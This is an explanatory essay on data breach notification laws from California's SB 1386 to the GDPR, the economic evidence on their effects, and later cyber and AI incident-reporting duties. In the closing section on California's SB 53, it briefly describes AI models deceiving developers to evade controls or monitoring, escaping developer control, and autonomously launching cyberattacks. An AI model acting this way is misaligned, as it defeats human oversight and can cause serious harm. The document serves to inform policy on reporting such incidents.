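# Data breach notification laws as a model for mandatory AI incident reporting

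## How breach notification spread from California to Europe, 2002 to 2018

A data breach notification law requires an organisation that loses control of personal data to report the loss. California passed the first one in 2002. Every US state now has such a law, and so does the European Union, where the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since placed reporting duties on developers of artificial intelligence. Like the breach laws, these duties have short deadlines and a defined triggering event.

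Most arguments about breach laws concern three parts of their design. The trigger is the event or finding that creates the duty to report. The clock is the deadline for the report and the moment it starts running. The recipient is whoever must receive the report, such as the people affected, a regulator, investors or the public. These parts depend on one another. If a 72-hour clock starts when a company becomes aware of a breach, a company that takes six weeks to become aware can meet the deadline even though it reports more than six weeks after the breach.

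### The payroll intrusion and SB 1386

In early April 2002 an unknown attacker broke into a payroll server at the Stephen P. Teale Data Center, a computing facility run by the state of California. The server held names, Social Security numbers and payroll deductions for all 265,000 state employees. Staff noticed the intrusion on May 7, during routine maintenance, and the employees heard about it on May 21. A police task force had told the centre to keep the breach quiet during the investigation. Skinner (2003) recounts in *California's Database Breach Notification Security Act* that the server sat outside the centre's firewall and that technicians had applied a needed patch to the other payroll server but not this one. The centre's director later told a state Senate subcommittee that nobody would ever be fully sure the data was safe.

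State Senator Steve Peace called a hearing for June 12 and soon afterwards rewrote his pending bill, SB 1386, to deal with the problem. Joseph Simitian carried a companion bill, AB 700, in the Assembly. The two bills put the same notification text into the same sections of the Civil Code. Governor Gray Davis signed both in September 2002, though lawyers usually cite only SB 1386.

The California Legislature's main concern was identity theft. Its *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002) cites 1,932 cases reported to the Los Angeles County Sheriff in 2000, up 108 percent from the previous year, and notes that victims must act quickly to limit the damage. Victims who weren't told of a breach were unlikely to act in time. An Assembly committee said hacked companies kept quiet out of embarrassment and fear of losing business.

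The mutual fund industry fought the bill. On June 14 its trade association, the Investment Company Institute, sent Peace a letter, *California Senate Bill 1386, June 2002* (2002), which began with cost. One member firm had 15 million shareholders, so at 37 cents a stamp a single breach would cost roughly $5 million in postage, which the shareholders would pay because mutual funds pass on their expenses. The Institute argued that better security would not spare them, since 90 percent of respondents to a survey conducted with the FBI had detected a breach in the previous twelve months. It also argued that notices would give hackers the publicity they wanted, tell them whether they had reached personal data, and worry customers about something outside their control. A company that never looked for intrusions would never have to report one, so the Institute objected that the bill would penalise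 companies that did look. If the state insisted on notice, the Institute wanted it to go to the police.

Some of these arguments were weak. The same survey found that only 34 percent of respondents had reported intrusions to law enforcement, which is a fair argument for a mandate of some kind. Customers could also act on a notice by canceling a card and alerting the credit bureaus, while victims who heard nothing usually took about fourteen months to discover the theft, according to figures Skinner cites.

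The point about deliberate ignorance is harder to answer, because SB 1386 contains no duty to monitor. Skinner replied that a company without logs cannot show that an intruder stayed out of its customer files, and so will send more notices than a company with good logs. He also expected courts to find a duty to monitor in contract or negligence law. His first argument applies only to a company that has already found an intruder, not to one that never looks.

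### What the 2002 text required

The Institute was attacking an early draft, which required notice if personal information "was, or may have been, accessed". The enacted law is narrower. A business or state agency must give notice when an unauthorised person has acquired a Californian's unencrypted personal information, or when it reasonably believes this has happened. The law also exempts an employee who obtains the data in good faith for the organisation's own purposes, which resolved another of the Institute's complaints.

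Businesses had lobbied for a stricter test that required proof of actual acquisition. Skinner points out that such proof tends to emerge only after someone has stolen a customer's identity. He also doubted that changing "accessed" to "acquired" would matter much in practice, since the detection software of 2003 could show that an intruder had opened a file but not that they had copied it.

"Personal information" has a short and closed definition. It means a person's first name or initial and last name, together with at least one of these:

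- a Social Security number;
- a driver's licence or California identification card number;
- an account or payment card number, along with any code or password needed to use it.

California's SB 1386 does not require notification when a stolen list contains only names and home addresses. It also does not apply to stolen paper files, because it covers only computerised data. Skinner describes a lab worker at Ligand Pharmaceuticals in San Diego who found old personnel records in a storage closet and used them to open 25 credit card accounts, which were used to buy $100,000 of goods. SB 1386 would not have applied even if this had happened after the law took effect in July 2003.

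The definition excluded encrypted data. This gave organisations a good reason to encrypt, but the legislature did not say how strong the encryption had to be, and a company did not have to notify anyone even if a thief took the key along with the data. Only in 2017 did a California amendment extend the duty to encrypted data if the key or credential was also compromised.

The California law sets no fixed deadline for notice. An organisation must notify people "in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay", but it may first take the time it needs to work out the scope of the breach and restore its systems. It may also wait if a law enforcement agency determines that notice would impede a criminal investigation. Under this provision, the Teale centre could lawfully have delayed notice for as long as the task force asked.

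California's law requires companies to notify each affected resident, normally in writing, on paper or electronically. If notice would cost more than $250,000 or reach more than 500,000 people, or if the company lacks contact details, it can instead send e-mail, post a notice on its website and notify major statewide media. A contractor that holds data for someone else must tell the owner immediately. Customers harmed by a violation can sue for damages. For years, no state agency received copies of the notices, so California had no official count of the breaches disclosed under the law.

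### ChoicePoint and the other states

For almost two years, California was the only state that required companies to notify people of data breaches. In February 2005, ChoicePoint, a Georgia company that sold files on individuals to employers, insurers and government agencies, wrote to about 35,000 Californians after criminals posing as small businesses had opened accounts and bought people's records. It did not at first notify victims elsewhere, where no law required it to. After protests from attorneys general in other states, it notified people across the country, about 145,000 in all by its count at the time. In 2006 it agreed to pay $15 million to settle charges brought by the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency.

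Skinner had reported in 2003 that one law firm was advising its clients to notify everyone affected in the United States, since treating Californians differently would invite criticism and lawsuits. ChoicePoint's first mailing, which went only to Californians, drew the kind of reaction the firm had warned about. It also made it easy for legislators in other states to ask their colleagues why Californians should learn of the theft when their own voters did not. More than twenty states passed breach notification laws in 2005. Alabama and South Dakota were the last states to pass one, in 2018.

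The copies kept the basic structure of SB 1386 but changed all three parts.

The biggest change to the trigger is the risk-of-harm threshold, a rule that excuses notification when the organisation judges that harm is unlikely. Most states adopted some version of it, but California and Illinois did not. The argument for a threshold is that notices can cause needless alarm, which was the Institute's old complaint, and that people who receive too many letters may stop reading them. The argument against it is that the company makes the decision and has an incentive to find that harm is unlikely. Florida's statute is meant to limit this temptation by requiring the company to investigate, consult law enforcement, record its conclusion in writing, keep the record for five years and send it to the state within 30 days.

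Many states now also require notice to the attorney general, often only when a breach affects more than a minimum number of residents. California joined them with a 2011 statute that requires an organisation notifying more than 500 residents to send the attorney general a sample copy of the letter. These reports made it possible to measure how long organisations took to notify people. According to figures in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of *AB 1035* (2019), the average time from discovery to notification was 40 days and the median was 30. A quarter of breaches took 16 days or less, and three quarters took 50 days or less.

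The committee was considering a 45-day limit, which it expected to impose little burden because the "vast majority" of notices already met it. But by its own figures, notice took longer than 50 days in about a quarter of breaches, and in some cases much longer. The health care company Kaiser waited nearly six months to tell at least 30,000 employees about a 2011 breach, a delay the attorney general considered unreasonable.

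Other states had already set fixed deadlines for notification. Florida, Colorado and Washington allow 30 days, Alabama and Ohio 45, and Texas and Connecticut 60. California had no fixed deadline until SB 446 took effect on January 1, 2026. Organisations there now have 30 calendar days from discovering or learning of a breach to notify residents, and those that must also send the attorney general a sample have to do so within 15 days of notifying residents. The law still allows delays for police requests, determining the scope of the breach and restoring systems. The limit is demanding even with these exceptions, because if the median in the attorney general's earlier data was 30 days, close to half of those breaches would have missed it.

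### Why Congress never replaced the state laws

Companies with customers in every state wanted a single rule. Congress could have provided one through federal preemption, meaning a national law that overrides state laws on the same subject. SB 1386 had done the same within California by expressly overriding city and county rules on breach notices. Senator Dianne Feinstein of California introduced a federal bill in 2003, and dozens followed after ChoicePoint. The House of Representatives passed one, the Data Accountability and Trust Act, in December 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. Another cleared a House committee in 2015 but went no further.

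The bills failed mainly because businesses wanted a national law in order to override state laws, while consumer groups and state attorneys general would accept a federal minimum that states could build on. Most of the serious bills combined preemption with a narrower trigger for notice than California's. The 2015 bill, for example, required notice only where there was a reasonable risk of identity theft, fraud or other economic harm. That would have reduced Californians' protection, and 47 attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders that year to oppose preemption. Congressional committees also competed for jurisdiction, and banks and retailers disagreed over who should bear the cost of stolen card numbers.

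Delay made agreement on a federal statute harder, because each new state law was another one it would have to override. Meanwhile, large companies adapted to the differing laws by building their procedures around the strictest states. Skinner had quoted a prediction that California's size might make SB 1386 a de facto national policy. That turned out to be roughly right, although it took statutes in all fifty states.

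### Europe starts with telecoms

In 2008, economists writing for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, recommended a general duty to report data breaches. The EU adopted its first such duty in 2009, but applied it only to telephone companies and internet access providers, by amending the ePrivacy Directive, the law on confidentiality in electronic communications. These companies had to report personal data breaches to a national authority without undue delay. They also had to tell subscribers and other individuals if a breach was likely to adversely affect their data or privacy, unless the data was unintelligible to outsiders. Banks, shops and hospitals had no equivalent duty under EU law.

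The order of recipients differs from California's. A regulator hears about every breach, and individuals hear about the worse ones.

From August 2013, Regulation 611/2013 required telecoms providers to notify the authority within 24 hours of detecting a breach, where feasible. Few companies understand an intrusion within a day, so the regulation allowed a provider to send basic facts first and the rest within the following three days. It also defined detection as the point at which the provider knows enough to make a meaningful report. Without such a definition, a provider could postpone the deadline by investigating for longer.

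The GDPR extended the breach notification duty to nearly every organisation that handles personal data. The European Commission had proposed a 24-hour deadline for notification in 2012, but the final text allowed 72 hours.

Article 33 of the GDPR requires a controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, to notify the data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach. If it reports later than that, it must explain the delay. The only breaches exempt are those "unlikely to result in a risk" to people's rights and freedoms. The report must describe the breach, the approximate number of people and records involved, the likely consequences and the controller's response. The controller may supply this information in phases. It must also keep an internal record of every breach, including those it does not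 report.

Article 34 sets a separate test for notifying individuals. The controller must tell them without undue delay when the breach is likely to put them at high risk. It need not do so if encryption made the data unreadable or later measures removed the high risk, and it can make a public announcement instead if contacting people individually would take disproportionate effort. The authority can overrule a controller that decides not to notify them. That power addresses the weakness of American risk-of-harm thresholds, since an official who has seen the report can check the company's judgement.

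The GDPR also defines a breach much more broadly than California's law does, covering the destruction, alteration or loss of any personal data as well as its theft. A hospital that loses its only copy of patient records has suffered a breach even if no outsider ever saw them.

The Commission now wants to loosen Article 33. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, would extend the deadline to 96 hours and, according to LexBlog (2025), require a report to the regulator only where a breach is likely to result in a high risk. The member states' governments have largely agreed. A June draft of the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) keeps both changes and justifies the second as aligning Article 33 with Article 34. The Council settled its position on October 21, 2026, and kept the 96-hour deadline (Diario Sabemos, *Bruselas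 quiere simplificar el RGPD*, 2026). The changes are not yet law, and negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament agrees its own position, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expected in February 2027.

The extra day probably matters little, since first reports are necessarily very general and the detail follows later, as a lawyer at White & Case (2026) observed. The higher threshold is the more serious change. According to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*, the EU's data protection bodies welcomed it because it would cut paperwork without weakening protection. But if a company wrongly decided that a breach posed no high risk, the authority would no longer receive the report that might have led it to disagree. The company would still have to document the breach, but the authority would have to ask for that record.

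### One stolen laptop under three laws

Suppose a thief steals a laptop from a salesman's car on Sunday night, and the salesman tells his employer at nine on Monday morning. The disk holds 10,000 unencrypted customer records, each with a name, a bank account number, and a government identity number of a type listed in the local law. The table shows the company's legal position if all the customers live in California in 2003, in Florida today, or in an EU country today.

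| | California, 2003 | Florida, today | GDPR, today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Reasonable belief that an unauthorised person has acquired the data | Unauthorised access to the data, unless the company finds identity theft or other financial harm unlikely | Loss or theft of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
| Clock | No fixed limit; police may ask for a delay | 30 days from determining, or having reason to believe, that a breach occurred | 72 hours from awareness for the authority; no fixed limit for customers |
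| Recipient | The customers | The customers, the state's Department of Legal Affairs and the credit bureaus | The data protection authority, and the customers because the risk is high |

In California, the company must send 10,000 letters, which costs $3,700 in stamps at the Institute's price of 37 cents each. In the EU, it must file its first report by 9 a.m. on Thursday, even if it doesn't know whether the thief has looked at the files.

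The results diverge further if the police find the laptop in a pawnshop ten days later and an examiner concludes that the thief looked briefly at the disk before selling the machine for cash. In Florida, the company could consult the police, record its view that financial harm is unlikely, and send that document to the state instead of mailing 10,000 letters. California's statute doesn't allow this, because its notice requirement doesn't depend on the likelihood of harm. In the EU, the company would have filed its first report a week earlier and would add the new findings to it.

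If the stolen disk held only names, delivery addresses and order histories, neither American law would apply, because neither lists those kinds of data. Under the GDPR, the company would probably still have to notify the authority, though perhaps not the customers. Under the Council's draft, it could well end up notifying no one and recording the theft only in its own files.

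## The economic case of 2008 and what later studies found

When ENISA's economists recommended a general breach notification duty for Europe in January 2008, at least 35 American states already had one. In *Security Economics and The Internal Market*, Anderson, Böhme and colleagues argued that computer systems often fail because of bad incentives rather than technical reasons, and that compulsory disclosure was a fairly cheap way to correct those incentives. Researchers have since used the American laws to test most steps of this argument, and the evidence supports some steps much better than others.

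### The argument

The economic case starts from information asymmetry, in which one party to a deal knows much more than the other. The economist George Akerlof described the result in a model of a town with 100 used cars for sale. Half are good and worth $2,000, and half are "lemons" worth $1,000. Only the sellers know which is which. No buyer will pay $2,000 for a car that may be a lemon, so owners of good cars keep them off the market and the price ends up near $1,000. Data security has a similar problem. Shoppers cannot see whether a shop patches its payment system, so a shop that pays for patching cannot charge for it, and a careless rival can undercut it.

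Other people also bear part of the cost when security fails. If a shop loses card numbers, cardholders, their banks and other merchants bear most of the losses. In *Security Economics and European Policy*, a shorter version of the report, Anderson and colleagues noted that where regulation is lax, banks can pass more of the cost of fraud to customers and merchants, and so have less reason to protect payment systems.

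Their example is a cash machine in St Andrews Street, Cambridge, where a skimmer was found in October 2007. A skimmer copies a card's magnetic strip while a small camera records the PIN. The police alerted the public, and local customers who heard the news on the radio could check their statements and have their losses refunded. A businessman visiting from Germany would probably have gone home without hearing about it. If he then complained about withdrawals he had not made, his bank would most likely have told him that he was liable, because his card had a chip and the thief had used the right PIN.

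Anderson and colleagues argued that a law like California's would require the bank to notify everyone who had used the cash machine while the skimmer might have been in place, including other banks' customers. British banks objected that contacting other banks' customers would be inconvenient, though their American operations seemed to manage it. The EU was then considering a notification duty for telecoms companies only, which would not have helped the businessman because it would not have applied to the bank.

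A victim who received a notice could dispute fraudulent withdrawals and point to the breach as their cause. Notices would also produce statistics, which were scarce because firms covered up their breaches. On this view, publicity would shame careless firms, which would then incur costs and lose customers to careful ones, but competent firms had nothing to fear. A legislature could get all this without writing security rules for every industry or imposing strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm from a breach even if it took every precaution.

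Anderson and colleagues also drew three lessons from American mistakes. They wanted firms to inform a central clearing house as well as the victims, because few states collected the notices in one place. Journalists, investors, researchers and regulators could then find even the smallest breaches. They wanted the law to set minimum standards of clarity, because some companies had buried notices in marketing material. Many notices had also puzzled people, so they wanted each one to explain what the recipient could do to reduce the risk.

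### Why more reports need not mean more breaches

Breach statistics soon became available. Anderson and colleagues plotted the breaches reported in the United States each month from 2000 to 2007 and found a steep rise from 2004. By the time they wrote, the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a non-profit that keeps a public list of breaches, had counted more than 215 million compromised records. A few huge incidents dominated such totals, including one at the retailer TJX that involved 94 million records, while the median breach involved about 8,000.

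They took the rise as a sign that the laws were working by getting firms to disclose breaches they had once hidden. The rise doesn't show whether security got better or worse, because the number of reported breaches depends on how many occur, what share of them firms detect, and what share of those they disclose. Suppose firms in a state suffer 1,000 breaches a year, detect half and disclose a tenth of those, which makes 50 reports. If a law then raises disclosure to half of detected breaches, and better security cuts the number of breaches to 800, reports quadruple to 200 even though breaches have fallen by a fifth. Reports can also fall without any improvement in security, since a firm that stops looking for intrusions will report fewer of them.

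Breakdowns by cause have the same weakness. Hacking accounted for more than half of reported breaches in 2003 and only 15 percent in 2007. Anderson and colleagues concluded that accidents increasingly caused data losses. But an employer has little reason to announce a lost laptop unless the law requires it, so part of the shift may come from employers starting to report these losses.

### Identity theft after the laws

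Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, avoided this problem by measuring identity theft instead of breaches. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by an average of 6.1 percent.

Romanosky and colleagues relied on states adopting the laws at different times. California's took effect in 2003, eight states followed in 2005, nineteen in 2006 and seventeen more by the end of 2009, which left five without one. If identity theft falls in a state after its law takes effect, compared with states that have no law yet, the law is a plausible cause. In a working version of the paper, which put the effect at 5.7 percent, they used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from all fifty states, grouped into six-month periods from 2002 to 2009. They adjusted for lasting differences between states, nationwide trends,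 income, unemployment, population, other consumer fraud and laws on credit reports.

The estimate is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.7 to 9.8 percent. The effect shrank to about 4 percent and was only marginally significant when measured in thefts per 100,000 people instead of percentage changes. A 2008 draft had found no statistically significant effect, which led a trade publication to announce that breach laws do not reduce identity theft. The blog post *Please read more carefully* objected that the data might not have been good enough to reveal an effect, and the later result partly supports this.

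The complaints also covered identity theft of every kind, including theft using stolen wallets and post, which breach laws should not affect. If breaches cause between a quarter and a third of identity theft, as surveys of the period suggested, a 5.7 percent fall in the total means a fall of roughly 17 to 23 percent in the part due to breaches. That is a large effect for a notification letter, which makes it more important to understand how the laws worked.

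### What people do with a notice

Victims may have protected themselves by closing accounts, asking lenders to verify their identity before granting credit, or freezing their credit reports. But surveys suggest that many do nothing. Romanosky and colleagues cite a Federal Trade Commission survey in which 44 percent of identity theft victims had ignored breach notices. After the ChoicePoint breach, fewer than 10 percent of the 163,000 people affected took up free credit monitoring. In a 2008 survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, 77 percent of respondents were concerned about the loss or theft of their data, but only 47 percent had used free or subsidised monitoring.

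The notices themselves may be part of the reason. Romanosky and colleagues cite evidence that very few letters told people which data the firm had lost or whom to call. Notice fatigue, in which people who get too many letters stop reading them, may also play a part. The identity theft figures hint at this. Romanosky and colleagues found a significant fall about a year after a law took effect but none at six or eighteen months. They suggested that the laws had briefly made people more careful, but the pattern is too uneven to prove it.

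In *Much Ado About Notification* (2006), Lenard and Rubin argued that ignoring a notice is usually the sensible choice. They started from an estimate attributed to Visa that criminals misuse 2 percent of compromised cards. An identity theft costs the victim about $1,000 in money and time, so the expected loss for someone whose data has leaked is $20. Notices arrive only after the firm has found the breach and worked out whom it affects, and Lenard and Rubin assumed that this delay halves their value. A notice is then worth at most $10 to the recipient. An hour spent checking accounts costs $15 at the average wage they used, and a replacement card costs the issuer $10 to $20.

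Lenard and Rubin worried more about overreaction than about postage. California's substitute notice rule effectively capped the direct cost at $250,000, so at $10 a person, a breach affecting more than 25,000 people could qualify for substitute notice. But frightened customers might go back to paper statements, which carried a higher risk of fraud, and data brokers might restrict useful information. Lenard and Rubin also thought that firms already had good reason to protect data, because businesses bore about $50 billion of the $55 billion annual cost of identity theft. In a longer paper, *An Economic Analysis of Notification Requirements for Data Security Breaches*, they recommended sending notices only to the customers most at risk.

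Their $10 figure is a good reason not to expect much from each letter, but the wider argument has gaps. Lenard and Rubin treat "businesses" as a single party. The retailer that loses card numbers is often not the bank that refunds the cardholders, so the $50 billion does not give the retailer the incentive they assume. They conceded a related point, that ChoicePoint had little commercial reason to warn the people in its files because it had no direct dealings with them. Their predictions that most people will ignore notices and that overreaction will be costly are also in some tension.

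More importantly, the $10 figure counts only what the recipient gains from acting on the letter. Anderson and colleagues expected much of the benefit to come from firms that improved their security to avoid having to send one, which would help people who never received a notice. Romanosky and colleagues valued the fall in identity theft at $86.9 million a year, counting only thefts reported to the Federal Trade Commission. The Commission received about 248,000 reports in 2005, when a survey firm put the number of victims at 8.9 million. If unreported thefts fell too, the saving was many times larger. But Romanosky and colleagues did not subtract the cost of the notices, so they did not establish whether the laws' benefits exceeded their costs.

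### Whether customers and investors punish the firm

Shaming firms works only if somebody responds to it. The early evidence came from event studies, which compare a company's share price around an announcement with the price predicted from movements in the wider market. Anderson and colleagues relied on a 2006 event study by Acquisti and two co-authors, which found a statistically significant fall on the day a firm disclosed a privacy breach. The fall was only 0.6 percent, or $60 million for a company worth $10 billion, and it soon passed.

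Other estimates were much larger. Lenard and Rubin cited a 2003 study by Garg, Curtis and Halper in which the share prices of companies that lost credit card information fell 9.3 percent on the first day and 14.9 percent over three days. Lenard and Rubin pointed out that these losses predated any duty to notify consumers, and concluded that markets could punish breaches without a law. But investors can react only to breaches they learn about, and a company facing a loss of that size has a strong reason to keep quiet.

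Customers seem even more forgiving than investors. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) studied the 2014 breach at Home Depot, the largest American home improvement chain, in which criminals stole 56 million card numbers. Home Depot appears to have learned of the theft when the journalist Brian Krebs reported it on September 2. Hydari and colleagues obtained debit card sales at 302 of its stores over the 20 weeks around that date. They reasoned that angry customers could easily leave only if a rival was close by, so they compared 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, Home Depot's main competitor, with 114 that were farther from one.

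Hydari and colleagues found no sign that the stores with a nearby rival lost business. The estimated change in sales was about zero, but the standard error was 9 percent, so a substantial loss remains possible. The estimate for the number of visits is more precise and makes a relative fall of more than about 5 percent unlikely. The comparison would miss any loss that affected all the stores equally, and results from a single chain selling timber and paint may not apply to banks or hospitals. Hydari and colleagues also mention an earlier study of another retailer, whose customers spent less in the breached sales channel, moved to the unaffected one, and gradually returned to their old habits.

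Breach notices may also shame the wrong firms. Verstraete and Zarsky (2021), in *Optimizing Breach Notification*, argue that suffering a breach is partly a matter of luck. A careful firm may face an unusually skilled attacker, while a careless one escapes attention for years. A notice reveals that a breach happened, but not whether the firm's security was reasonable. This weakens the assurance that competent firms have nothing to fear, and gives customers only part of the information they lacked.

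### Whether firms improved their security

Firms might still improve their security to avoid the letters, lawsuits and calls from regulators. Romanosky and colleagues cite a 2007 study by the Samuelson law clinic at Berkeley as evidence that firms were investing in security and operations after the laws passed. The study does not show how much of that spending the laws caused, since online crime was growing at the same time.

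Two later studies of whether the laws reduced breaches reached opposite conclusions. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, compared states before and after adoption and found no decrease in the number or size of breaches, whatever the type of law. Kim, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification*, also used the fact that states adopted their laws at different times, but found that firms suffered significantly fewer breaches afterwards.

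Both studies could use only breaches that somebody had discovered and made public. According to George Mason University's *George Mason research reveals massive failures in U.S. cybersecurity laws* (2024), Vaaler and Greenwood took theirs from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, whose data starts in 2005, two years after California's law took effect. If the laws made firms disclose more, the extra reports could have hidden a real improvement, so their result is weaker evidence of failure than it looks. The same bias would make a decrease like the one Kim and colleagues found harder to detect, which counts in favour of their result. But firms looking less hard for intrusions, as the mutual fund industry had warned in 2002, could also produce a decrease, so the question remains open.

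### Which provisions made a difference

Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, also used identity theft complaints, from 2000 onwards, to estimate the effect of each provision separately. Kesari compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted average of states without it, chosen so that the average had followed a similar path in complaints before adoption. The estimated effect is the difference in complaints between the two after adoption.

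| Provision | Average change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify the people affected | −5.55% |
| Right of consumers to sue | −3.40% |
| Notice to credit reporting agencies | −7.71% |
| Fixed time limit for notice | −9.32% |
| Notice to a state regulator | −9.58% |
| Notice when a thief takes encrypted data along with the key | −11.46% |
| No risk-of-harm threshold | +4.91% |

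The figure for the basic duty is close to the one Romanosky and colleagues found, but it draws on the same body of complaints, so it is not fully independent confirmation. The estimates also vary in quality. Averaged across states, the twins for the time limit matched much less closely before adoption than those for any other provision. The method cannot easily separate the effects of provisions that a state adopted together. A firm that improves its security because of one state's law also protects customers in the comparison states, which would make the laws look less effective than they are.

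Kesari expected identity theft to fall in states without a risk-of-harm threshold, because firms there could not excuse themselves from disclosing damaging breaches. Instead, as the last row shows, identity theft reports rose by about 5 percent in those states. The extra notices may have made people more likely to report thefts, though Kesari found little evidence that notices have this effect. Another possible explanation is notice fatigue, in which warnings about trivial breaches teach people to ignore the serious ones. The estimate excludes California, the best-known state without a threshold, for lack of earlier data, and Romanosky and colleagues had found no significant difference between strict and lenient laws. This single result gives some support to the view that individuals can receive too many notices.

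Notice to a regulator, however, accompanied one of the largest falls in the table, which supports the central clearing house that Anderson and colleagues wanted. Together, the two results fit the GDPR's arrangement, in which organisations tell the authority about most breaches and individuals about only the worst, better than they fit the current proposal to tell the authority about fewer. But the evidence is American. *An Analysis of the Effectiveness of the EU Data Breach Notification Obligation* (Nieuwesteeg and Faure, 2018) assessed the European duty shortly before it took effect and found no reliable data on the effects of such duties in the EU.

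The best-supported parts of the 2008 argument are that firms will not reliably disclose breaches unless a law requires it, that a legal duty reveals many more breaches, and that identity theft falls modestly afterwards. The reason for the fall is less clear, since many recipients ignore their notices and researchers disagree about whether breaches became rarer. The claim that customers will leave careless firms has the least support. Home Depot's customers learned of one of the largest card thefts on record and, as far as the data shows, kept shopping there. This weakens the case for relying on publicity alone instead of security rules and liability. The provisions associated with the largest falls in identity theft gave a regulator information, set a deadline or closed a loophole, and none of them depends on customers leaving.

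## From cyber incident reports to AI incident laws, 2022 to 2026

Breach notification laws don't require a company to tell anyone about an attack that shuts down a pipeline but never touches customer records. In 2022 and 2023 the EU and the United States adopted three sets of rules to close this gap. The rules kept the short deadlines of breach law but required companies to report to governments or investors. The AI laws that followed resemble these cyber rules more closely than they resemble SB 1386.

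### Reporting the attack instead of the lost data

The EU's second directive on network and information security, NIS2, dates from December 2022 and mainly covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health. They must report any incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption to their services, severe financial loss or considerable damage to others. They must send a national authority or emergency response team an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. For the most important organisations, member states must set the maximum fine at €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, or higher.

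The American counterpart is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). It requires companies in critical sectors to report a substantial attack to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. To encourage candour, Congress exempted the reports from public records law and barred regulators from punishing a company based solely on what it reported. The reporting requirements don't take effect until CISA issues a final rule. The agency proposed a rule in April 2024, missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 for the final version, and moved its target to May 2026.

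The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, adopted its own rule in July 2023. A listed company must publish a description of any material cyber incident, meaning one that a reasonable investor would consider important, within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. The company must make that decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident, but it still has some control over when the four days begin. The Attorney General can postpone publication if it would endanger national security or public safety.

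### Two duties in the EU AI Act

Article 73 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps to run a power grid. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. A serious incident is one in which the system directly or indirectly causes:

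- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It normally has at most 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation that spreads across several member states. The provider may file an incomplete report first and add to it later. Member states set the penalties.

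Article 73 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. On July 27, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system. Because Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, it will have little practical effect until those dates.

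Article 55 has applied since August 2025. It covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations does. Providers of these models must report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The article sets no deadline in days, but a voluntary code of practice does for the companies that sign it: two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model, 10 for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. In November 2025 the Commission published a reporting template for the code, in which providers describe the chain of events and analyze the root cause. Since August 2026 the Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is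 higher.

### California's four critical safety incidents

California first tried to regulate the most advanced models in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by state Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required safeguards before training, independent audits and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, incident reports within 72 hours. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because it singled out large models without, in his view, considering how people used them, and he asked for rules grounded in evidence.

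Newsom then convened a working group of academics and policy experts, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The group's recommendations included a government system for reporting harm from AI, with mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. Wiener revised another bill, SB 53, based on the group's advice, and the law took effect on January 1, 2026.

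The duty falls on frontier developers, which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines as those that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy.
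2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

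Three of the four categories therefore require actual harm. The bill was broader until amendments shortly before passage limited some categories to incidents that result in harm. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists this among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. Oddly, if a model launched a cyberattack on its own that destroyed $900 million of property but injured nobody, the developer would have to report it only if the model had also deceived the developer in the way the fourth category describes. The damage would be too small for the second category, and the first and third would not apply.

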